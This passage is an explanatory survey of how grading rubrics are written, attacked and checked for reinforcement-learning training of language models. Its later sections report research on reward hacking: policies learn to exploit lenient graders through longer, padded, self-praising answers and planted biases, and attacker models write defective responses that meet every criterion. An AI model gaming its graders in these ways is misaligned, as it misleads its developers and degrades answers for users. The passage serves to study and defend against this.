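The Canada and Washington examples come from the instructions given to a rubric-writing model in *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The instructions also suggest that a model should fail about half of the criteria. This suits GRPO because a criterion separates rollouts best when about half of them meet it.

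### What experts add

Experts know about requirements that a prompt leaves unstated, but their time is expensive. According to *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of expert rubrics can take hundreds of physicians or bankers to write.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured what is lost when a model writes the criteria instead. Their benchmark has 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences. Two annotators wrote criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their work, usually into four to six yes-or-no checks. Language models then chose the better response in each pair with no rubric, with a generated rubric or with the human one:

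| Judge | No rubric | Generated rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Human rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points over generated ones across the seven judges tested. Sampling more rubrics or asking the model to refine them barely helped. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two human criteria per prompt, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric it had generated.

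One prompt asks for Java code that converts database queries from SQL to MongoDB in "all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human-written rubric requires the response to state this and list the cases it covers. The generated rubric requires a particular library and design pattern, so it favours a response that falsely claims to handle every case over one that states its limits.

Depending on the method, generated rubrics covered only 26–54% of the human criteria, and 54–76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. The paper calls the unmatched criteria hallucinations, but some may be reasonable requirements that the annotators left out. The 27-point gap in choosing the better of two responses is probably smaller on ordinary prompts, because the benchmark favours pairs in which the worse response looks better, for instance by being longer. This is also why some judges do worse than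 chance without a rubric. The benchmark tests judging, and the gap may not be similar after training.

*RubricRAG* (2026) also found that generated health criteria lack the clinical detail of expert ones. Showing the model expert rubrics for similar prompts brought its criteria closer to the experts' in wording and meaning. But when Tkachenko and colleagues gave a model expert rubrics from other tasks as examples, the resulting rubrics were no better. Criteria that resemble an expert's may still omit what a particular prompt needs.

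A small amount of expert time can go further if the same criteria apply to every prompt. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The team turned these explanations into four criteria, such as preserving the names and numbers in the question. The reward combined these criteria with an automatic measure of the search results.

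With this reward, 44% of rollout groups contained different scores, compared with 6.5% under a right-or-wrong reward. The proportion of relevant results found among the top three rose by up to 6%. Some of the finer grading comes from the automatic measure, so the experts' criteria don't account for all of these gains. Four general criteria also suit a narrow task like query rewriting better than they suit a medical question whose answer depends on the patient.

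### Reference answers and contrasting responses

A cheaper option is to show a model a reference answer and have it write the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* produced its 40,000 rubrics this way. The method costs little when a dataset already has good answers.

To measure how much such context helps, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked the same eight responses to each prompt under a generated rubric and an expert one, then correlated the two rankings (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation). When one trained rubric generator received reference material and example responses in addition to the prompt, the correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.35 on finance and law tasks and from 0.17 to 0.28 on HealthBench.

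A reference can also mislead the model. When the same team had a model turn differences from an expert's answer into criteria, the model often made requirements out of incidental choices in that answer. A response that solved the problem in another valid way would then lose points. The reference may also not be very good. The human-written responses in HealthBench did not score highly on the benchmark's rubrics.

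In contrastive generation, a model compares a better response with a worse one and writes criteria that explain the difference. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) used this method to build a large collection of rubrics with two kinds of criteria. *Hard rules* are explicit constraints, such as a word limit. *Principles* are qualities the prompt leaves implicit, such as supporting a complaint with specific facts. Its rubric-based reward model outperformed others of similar size by 8.4%.

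Contrastive generation can reuse existing preference data, so the main extra requirement is computation. *CDRRM* (2026) also has a model judge the pair again using the new rubric, and discards the rubric if the verdict contradicts the known preference. A rubric that passes this check can account for the preference, but it may do so for the wrong reason. For example, a criterion that rewards length would pass if the preferred response happened to be longer.

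### 110,000 synthetic rubrics

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, combined several of these methods to produce about 110,000 rubrics for medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. They generated each rubric in three stages, from coarse to fine:

1. A model writes criteria from the prompt, a response to it and a list of general principles. The response keeps the criteria relevant to the task.
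2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each produce a set of criteria. A model merges the sets and removes duplicates and conflicts.
3. A model compares two high-scoring responses and adds harder criteria. For example, a check that code is correct might become a check that it handles an unusual case efficiently.

The medical and writing rubrics have more than 30 criteria on average. Even Qwen3-235B, a large model, earned only about 60% of the available points.

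The most useful test kept the medical prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards* and replaced only their rubrics. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 47.7 on HealthBench after training with the original rubrics and 62.1 after training with the new ones. The new rubrics probably had several times as many criteria (the originals averaged 7.5), so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

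After SFT on high-scoring responses followed by rubric training, the small model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, slightly above GPT-5's 67.2. Training on detailed medical rubrics is good preparation for HealthBench, which also grades responses with detailed medical rubrics. Rubric training did not make the model as capable as GPT-5 in other fields. It produced a separate version of the model for each domain, and the science version scored 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with GPT-5's 85.7.

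### Why errors among the best responses matter most

Ordinary rubrics often give the same score to a good response and an excellent one, a problem that RubricHub's third stage addresses. *Chasing the Tail* argues that such errors in scoring the best responses are the main cause of *over-optimisation*, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

The argument starts from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The ideal trained policy gives each response a probability proportional to

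(starting probability) · exp(r/β),

where r is the reward and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Because of the exponential, training moves most of the probability to responses with the highest rewards. If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of the starting model's responses ends up with 63% of the probability, and the bottom half with 0.7%.

Suppose the reward puts half of the responses in exactly the wrong order and ranks the rest perfectly. The formula gives these results for true quality, expressed as the share of the starting model's responses that the trained model would beat on average:

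| Reward's errors | Responses beaten |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| Worst half in reverse order | 89.8% |
| Best half in reverse order | 59.5% |

A reward can thus be wrong about the worse half of all responses and do almost no harm. This result assumes ideal optimisation, which a real GRPO run only approximates, but it is a good reason to spend effort on criteria that distinguish excellent responses.

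The starting model seldom writes excellent responses, so Zhang and colleagues took excellent responses from stronger models. A reward model trained directly on these might learn to reward the stronger model's style, whereas a rubric can be limited to the features that matter. Their program scores the candidate responses with the current rubric, selects the top two, and asks GPT-4.1 to revise the rubric to capture the difference between them. It then repeats this with the new rubric. For one patient with serious symptoms, two responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that only one of them met, about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

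They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on several versions of the rubrics. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set came from a wider range of strong models. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B on health prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. HealthBench and PRBench-Finance use expert-written criteria:

| Training | Health win rate | HealthBench | PRBench-Finance |
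|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on great responses | 25.8% | 30.0 | 22.2 |
| Initial rubrics | 21.7% | 30.0 | 26.9 |
| Refined with 1 good pair | 22.4% | 29.1 | 26.9 |
| Refined with 1 great pair | 26.5% | 31.6 | 28.4 |
| Refined with 4 great pairs | 31.4% | 33.5 | 29.6 |
| Refined with 4 great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 35.1 | 30.2 |

GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics. The team chose it so that they could study over-optimisation without a mismatch between the rubric writer's preferences and the judge's. The 5.1-point gain on HealthBench and the 3.2-point gain in finance are therefore more convincing evidence of general improvement than the win rate.

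In longer runs, models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then got worse quickly. Models trained on the refined, diverse rubrics also got worse, but much later.

The improvement seems to depend on how well the rubrics judge strong responses, but less closely than the theory suggests. Refining the rubrics with four pairs of great responses raised their agreement with GPT-4.1 on strong responses from 40.3% to 49.2%, counting ties as errors. Refining them with diverse pairs led to slightly lower agreement, 47.9%, but produced a better policy.

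### Rubrics that change during training

Even a good rubric becomes less useful during training. As the policy learns to meet a criterion, every rollout passes it in more and more groups, and the criterion contributes nothing to the updates from those groups. The remaining differences in reward come from other criteria, including any that reward the wrong thing. The policy may also have learned to pass a criterion without doing what its author intended.

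Evolving rubrics change their criteria as the policy changes. Online rubric elicitation, which Rezaei and colleagues introduced in 2025, derives new criteria from pairwise comparisons of responses. DR Tulu, the research agent mentioned earlier, was also trained with evolving rubrics. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored 50.2 on HealthBench in *RubricHub*'s comparison, but this score alone doesn't show how much the evolving rubrics contributed.

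EvoLM (Shan and Shao) builds preference pairs from the policy's own outputs. It favours rubrics that lead a fixed judge to score the preferred response well above the other. As the policy improves, so do the responses in the pairs, and the rubrics must be sensitive to subtler differences between them.

Changing the rubric also creates problems. If a program drops a criterion because every rollout passes it, the reward no longer keeps the policy from forgetting that behaviour. Scores from different stages of training also stop being comparable, so the reward curve may stay flat while the policy improves on harder criteria. Shan and Shao warn of feedback loops in which the rubric and policy drift together, away from what users want. Evaluating against a fixed set of expert criteria would reveal this drift.

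### Attacking a rubric before training

RubricArmor looks for loopholes before the policy can exploit them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of a rubric that checks only whether a response names Paris as the capital of France. A response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Their program alternates between attack and repair:

1. An attacker model writes a bad response that meets every criterion. The attack succeeds if the grader gives it full marks and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect.
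2. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect. The program accepts the revision if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer model finds that the other valid criteria have survived.

The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. The resulting rubric stays fixed during training, unlike those of EvoLM and DR Tulu.

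On nine sets of response pairs, RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better response 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics from a single request to the same model and 74.0% for the *Chasing the Tail* method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad response. The number of criteria grew only slightly, from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer rubrics.

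Yang and colleagues then trained three policies with GRPO on 2,000 prompts. The scores below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, with a correction for length:

| Rubrics | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 15.6% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| From a single request | 18.2% | 30.2% | 41.7% |
| *Chasing the Tail* method | 22.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% |
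| RubricArmor | 24.3% | 33.6% | 42.4% |

RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three benchmarks, but on the strongest policy tested it gained only 0.7 points over rubrics generated in a single request. It can repair only the loopholes its attacker finds, and a policy trained on thousands of rollouts may find others. The experiments did not measure how often the trained policies exploited their rubrics.

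### Rubricon and the remaining distance from experts

Rubricon also improves rubrics before training, but it uses differences between strong and weak models as a guide. For each criterion, it calculates

edge = pass rate of the stronger model − pass rate of the weaker model.

In the main experiments, the stronger model was GPT-5.1 and the weaker one Llama-3.1-8B. A negative edge suggests that the criterion rewards the wrong thing. The program writes five draft rubrics and keeps the one with the highest average edge. It then adds criteria from the other drafts, from requirements in the prompt, and from faults in responses written to test the rubric. After removing criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that an evasive response could meet, it repeats the additions and removals once.

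One HealthBench prompt describes a friend with a swollen throat after eating peanuts. The draft rubric's ranking of eight responses correlated at 0.61 with the physicians' ranking. Adding criteria reduced the correlation to 0.42, partly because responses could easily meet some of them by saying little. After the program removed such criteria, the correlation rose to 0.93.

The averages are much lower. The table compares Rubricon with the trained OpenRubrics generator, a coding agent free to choose its own procedure, and RRD, a method that repeatedly splits broad criteria into narrower ones:

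| Correlation with expert rubrics | ProfBench (professional) | ACE (consumer) | PRBench (finance, law) | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Coding agent | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| RRD | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Rubricon | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

The comparison puts OpenRubrics at a disadvantage because it used an 8-billion-parameter model and received only the prompt. Rubricon's average of 0.43 is 9% higher than RRD's 0.39, but still far from agreement with the experts. Simply combining all five drafts gave 0.40 with 103 criteria per prompt, while Rubricon used about 32.

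Tkachenko and colleagues also tested whether better agreement leads to better training. They split 1,704 HealthBench prompts into 1,204 for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on rubrics from either Rubricon or RRD. Scored against physicians' criteria on the evaluation prompts, the Rubricon model got 73.9% and the RRD model 70.8%, a difference of 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.3). That interval reflects variation between prompts, and repeated training runs might vary more.

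The Rubricon model's score was 20.5% higher than before training, which implies a starting score of about 61%. RRD's rubrics therefore provided roughly three-quarters of the gain. The paper doesn't report a model trained on the physicians' own criteria, so the experiment doesn't show how much expert rubrics would have added. Both methods still relied on expert labour, because they used physician-written responses to generate the rubrics.

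### When one model family does everything

One language model can write the criteria, grade the responses and serve as the policy. This requires few resources, but it removes chances to catch a mistake. Suppose a criterion writer and a separate evaluator each miss 20% of serious faults. If their misses are independent, 4% of serious faults get past both, but if they miss the same faults, 20% do. A policy from the same model family may also be prone to those faults, and training will not correct them.

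On the safety prompts in *RubricBench*, DeepSeek-v3.2 chose the better response 31% of the time with rubrics it had generated and 95% of the time with human ones, which suggests how large a shared blind spot could be. Its own rubrics often had no criterion for when to refuse. If such a model wrote the rubrics for safety training, the policy would get little credit for refusing a dangerous request, however carefully the grader applied the rubrics.

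Signals from other models don't necessarily solve the problem. In Rubricon's main experiments, GPT-5.1 wrote both the criteria and the stronger responses. A feature common in GPT-5.1's responses but not in Llama-3.1-8B's could therefore produce a positive edge even if users don't care about that feature. In RubricArmor's training experiments, GPT-4.1-mini graded the rollouts and GPT-4.1 judged the final policies, so some of the measured improvement may reflect preferences the two models share.

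RubricHub reduces the risk by combining criteria from different developers' models, though models trained on similar data can still make similar mistakes. Rubricon's training result is better protected because physicians wrote the criteria used to grade the final responses. Regrading those responses also gave a similar lead over RRD, 2.7 points with GPT-5 mini and 3.5 with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 3.2 from the original Gemini grader. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts review generated rubrics before use. This takes much less time than writing rubrics from scratch, and experts can catch omissions that every model in the process shares.

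## How are rubric graders checked, and how do models exploit them?

A grader's mistakes become part of the reward, so it makes sense to compare its verdicts with experts' verdicts before training begins. HealthBench provides the best-known data for this. Physicians wrote its criteria, and OpenAI also had two to five physicians judge the same responses against 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, collecting 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians.

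*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one response judged against one criterion. Differences in how strict physicians were explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences in how hard criteria were to meet explained 15.8%. The rest was specific to the case. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer prompts would therefore help, but missing context and ambiguity explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

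### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A grader makes a *false positive* when it credits a criterion the response fails, and a *false negative* when it denies credit for one the response meets. A simple agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these errors and can be high even for a poor grader. HealthBench's physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them on 77% of verdicts.

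Researchers therefore often report *macro-F1*. If TP is the number of criteria correctly credited, TN the number correctly rejected, and FP and FN the numbers of false positives and false negatives, then

F1 for "met" = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

F1 for "not met" = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The grader that always answers "met" gets 0.87 and 0, for a macro-F1 of 0.44. GPT-4.1 reached 0.709 on HealthBench. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, with rates between 55% and 75% in both comparisons.

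A rubric grader's measured accuracy depends on whose verdicts serve as the standard. The Chinese medical benchmark *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared its automated grader with two groups of physicians on the same 82,500 decisions. The grader's macro-F1 was 0.844 against the group made up mostly of residents and 0.808 against the more senior group.

They also depend on whether the criteria suit the setting. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan. Two physicians agreed on 75.6% of verdicts. Adapting criteria to Japanese emergency numbers, medicines and guidelines, instead of only translating them, changed 17.7% of the verdicts on the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% from grading noise alone.

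Matching the physicians' level of agreement is weaker evidence that a grader is suitable for training than for evaluation. Physicians' disagreements vary from case to case, so many of them average out. A grader used in training scores hundreds of thousands of rollouts, and if the same trick always raises its scores, the policy has many chances to learn it.

### Weak and strong graders

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a policy trains against such a grader. They first compared candidate graders with a panel of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The responses came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training, and the rubrics from RubricHub. Each cell of the table gives the figure for medicine, then the one for science. Agreement is with the panel's majority, and the two kinds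 of error are shares of all verdicts:

| Grader | Agreement | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% / 93.0% | 4.4% / 4.1% | 3.0% / 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% / 92.1% | 4.8% / 5.5% | 3.2% / 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% / 90.8% | 5.0% / 5.7% | 4.5% / 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% / 75.8% | 10.3% / 19.8% | 6.8% / 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% / 67.5% | 37.1% / 31.0% | 1.0% / 1.5% |

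The weaker graders' errors are mostly false positives, which are probably more dangerous in training than false negatives. A false positive gives a response credit for something it didn't do, and such a response is often easier to produce than one that did it.

The panel stands in for human experts, so Mahmoud and colleagues also compared it with expert verdicts on about 3,200 criteria in each domain. The panel's members had macro-F1 scores of 79–81 (on a scale of 100), GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both domains, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. These scores support ranking GPT-OSS-120B above GPT-4o-mini. But the panel was no closer to the experts than GPT-OSS-120B was, so it is not necessarily right when the two disagree.

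### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues then trained the Qwen model with GRPO in both domains, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, the training grader and the panel graded the policy's responses to the same 300 test prompts. A criterion is *newly credited* if the training grader credits it now but did not do so 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is

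(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

Suppose the training grader newly credits three criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one weighted 3. The rate is 3/10, or 30%. If even one panel model accepted that criterion, the rate would be zero, so the measure is conservative.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
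|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the panel therefore did not recognise most of what the policy appeared to learn late in training. Larger policies were just as prone to this. For Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

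The rate can rise even if the policy exploits the grader no more often, because it also rises when genuine gains fall. If a policy makes ten genuine gains and six false ones in one period, the rate is 38% (with equal weights). If it makes three genuine gains and six false ones in the next, the rate is 67%.

HealthBench scores are separate evidence that the policy got worse. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%. GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising while the HealthBench score fell, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the decline.

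### How graders get it wrong

To find out why the graders gave credit wrongly, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each of 53,447 errors from the explanations that the training grader and panel had given. A smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples here are invented:

| Error | Share | Criterion | Response credited by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Recommends paracetamol and gives the maximum daily dose | "Take paracetamol for the fever." |
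| Assuming unstated content | 34.6% | Explains that antibiotics do not work against viruses | "You don't need antibiotics for a cold." |
| Matching imprecisely | 29.4% | Says that the booster is due six months after the first dose | "You will need a booster later on." |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both graders, in both domains and throughout training. The policies produced more and more of the kinds of text that graders tend to misread, and did not seem to discover a single trick.

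Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should prevent many errors of the most common type. The prompt in these experiments already told the grader to credit a criterion only if the response met every part, but the grader still made these errors. Developers can also word a criterion to require, for example, "an explicit statement that antibiotics do not work against viruses", though a weak grader may still credit a response that only implies it.

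### When the rubric leaves something out

A perfect grader can still reward a bad response if the rubric omits what is wrong with it. To separate this problem from grading errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model with the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel compared them on 500 prompts, once using the rubric and once without it.

Both comparisons produced a majority winner on 432 prompts. The trained policy won 86% of them when the panel used the rubric, while the original model won 82% when it did not. The panel also rated each response from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

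| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Better grading reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. In medicine, GPT-5.4 rated overall quality 2.26 points lower after training with GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 points lower after training with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

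The decline may be exaggerated because the judges in the comparisons without a rubric were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate response. The decline was also much smaller on HealthBench's prompts, where the same policy's overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects there to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, but these ratings did not use any criteria, and the policy was trained on RubricHub's criteria. A more likely reason is that the policy's responses grew less on HealthBench's prompts, to 1.7 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times on RubricHub's.

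The weighting of the RubricHub criteria could still explain why the policy changed as it did. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain but can't foresee every false or irrelevant statement a model might add. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and unwanted-content criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

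The responses also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more false ones (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false showed no such correlation, so the policy may have made more false claims simply because it made more claims.

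These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation by training a policy on a rebalanced rubric. Possible remedies include giving more weight to correctness and brevity, or using evolving rubrics, which add criteria as new faults appear.

### A signal for when to stop

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper check, the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy's own probabilities:

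1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten responses to each test question.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these responses with the rubric in its prompt.
3. Compute the same average without the rubric.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it.

The gap is normally negative because the rubric makes these responses easier to predict. If the policy gives each token a typical probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is ln(0.40) − ln(0.50) = −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap narrows to −0.11. A gap near zero means the policy writes much the same way with or without the rubric.

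The rubric-guided responses work as a target because the panel scores them highly. In medicine, even the untrained model earned 75% of the available reward when given the rubric and 25% without it. No trained policy that answered without the rubric came close to 75%.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, while the training reward peaked at or near the end. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, across three sizes of policy, stopping where the gap was narrowest lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45–1.81% for stopping where the training reward peaked. The main benefit of stopping at the narrowest gap may therefore be avoiding wasted training.

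The gap can't reveal a fault the rubric doesn't cover, because the policy writes the comparison text to satisfy the same rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept narrowing until the end, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric.

### Is a cheap grader good enough?

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict these warnings in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, and also trained the largest on PRBench's legal and financial tasks. They screened 52 graders and selected 12 for training. Three frontier models then scored the resulting policies on held-out prompts.

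Training the 8-billion-parameter policy with Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, as the grader gave scores within one point of those from the best grader, on average. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks with Gemma cost about $0.45, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6 under the more careful procedure used for evaluation. Choosing the cheapest grader with at least 80% accuracy was riskier. It lowered scores by 2.7 points on average, but by 6.2 points on the main HealthBench evaluation, where the policy achieved only 46% of the available improvement.

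Agreement with the frontier models was a poor guide to which grader would train the best policy. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B both had an F1 of about 0.76 on HealthBench's hard prompts. The policy, also Qwen3-8B, did very well with Gemma as its grader but ended up worse than before training with Qwen3-8B as its grader.

Training can tolerate many errors if they are random. Suppose a grader wrongly credits a failed criterion with probability a and wrongly rejects a met one with probability b, whatever else the response contains. The expected verdict is then

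a + (1 − a − b) · (true verdict).

With a = b = 0.2, the average difference between meeting and failing a criterion shrinks to 60% of its true size but keeps its sign. More rollouts average out the noise. In an earlier experiment that Plesner and colleagues describe, adding artificial errors to up to 20% of the coding rewards lowered the final score by only about one point.

The formula fails when the chance of an error depends on something the policy can change. If a grader accepts vague statements, the policy can raise its expected reward by being vaguer, and more samples only make that increase easier to detect. The errors that Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued are of this kind. An overall agreement rate does not distinguish them from random mistakes, which may be why graders with equal F1 can produce such different policies.

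The two papers also used different criteria and training settings. Plesner and colleagues used physicians' criteria for the medical tasks, and about 22% of the weight in HealthBench's criteria goes to checking for errors and unwanted content, compared with under 9% in RubricHub's. Their runs lasted about 100 steps with eight rollouts per prompt, while the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini used sixteen and peaked on HealthBench at step 200. Differences in learning rate and other settings make step counts hard to compare, but the shorter runs may have ended before exploitation became serious.

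Plesner and colleagues scored their policies with the same kind of rubric they trained on, so they can't tell whether quality fell in ways the rubrics missed. They also didn't run a dedicated test for exploitation, and most of their comparisons are based on single runs.

Their main result is consistent with the earlier one. At their best checkpoints, the policies trained with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B differed by less than three points on HealthBench, similar to the gaps between adequate graders in the newer study. A cheap grader can also be accurate. GPT-OSS-20B costs even less than Gemma 4 26B and agreed with the panel on more than 90% of verdicts. A cheap grader can therefore be sensible for a short run, provided that a stronger one checks the policy along the way, but the title's claim is too broad for long runs.

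### Planting a bias on purpose

With an ordinary grader, nobody knows all the biases that a policy might exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by adding a known one:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 if the response has the planted feature.

The features were particular words, blessings, self-praise and a fixed format. Self-praise is a realistic choice, because AdvancedIF had found that policies wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool graders.

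They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, HealthBench and an instruction-following set called VerInstruct. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. In the table, the *onset* is the step at which the feature had become common in high-scoring responses and the reward had diverged from the ordinary score. The odds ratio, calculated from the first 60 steps, is above 1 if the feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones.

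| Dataset | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | step 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | step 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |

Features that were common in good answers spread earlier, probably because training rewarded them along with the good content. A feature found mostly in poor answers takes longer to spread because those answers get lower ordinary rubric scores. Once exploitation had begun, all the features except the fixed format spread quickly. The model could produce the fixed format only 66% of the time even when asked, compared with at least 95% for the others.

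Biases that models took longer to exploit could still do serious damage. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the grader was biased to reward self-praise, which took 460 steps to emerge, the score fell to 36.1. Self-praise also did the most damage on VerInstruct. A short trial run can therefore look healthy even when the grader will cause serious trouble later. However, the planted bonus was probably much larger than most natural biases, so the onset steps do not predict when ordinary runs will go wrong.

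Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for exploitation in training logs without knowing which feature they planted. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about what changed, measures how often that feature occurs and narrows down when it spread. The better version of the agent estimated the onset of exploitation to within 16 steps of the reference in five runs, and was 82 steps off in the sixth. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

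### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step to make exploitation harder. All rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, and evaluation uses the full rubric. The grader already judges every criterion in one call, so the method adds almost no overhead.

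Their Qwen3-8B policy trained on RubricHub's medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored it on hard prompts from HealthBench. Without dropout, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave the same responses climbed to 72%. Researchers had earlier seen the same rise and fall with learned reward models. In science, the policy's score on the ResearchQA test fell much further.

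The table compares each run's highest score from Claude with its average over steps 400–600:

| | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late | Science: peak | Science: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

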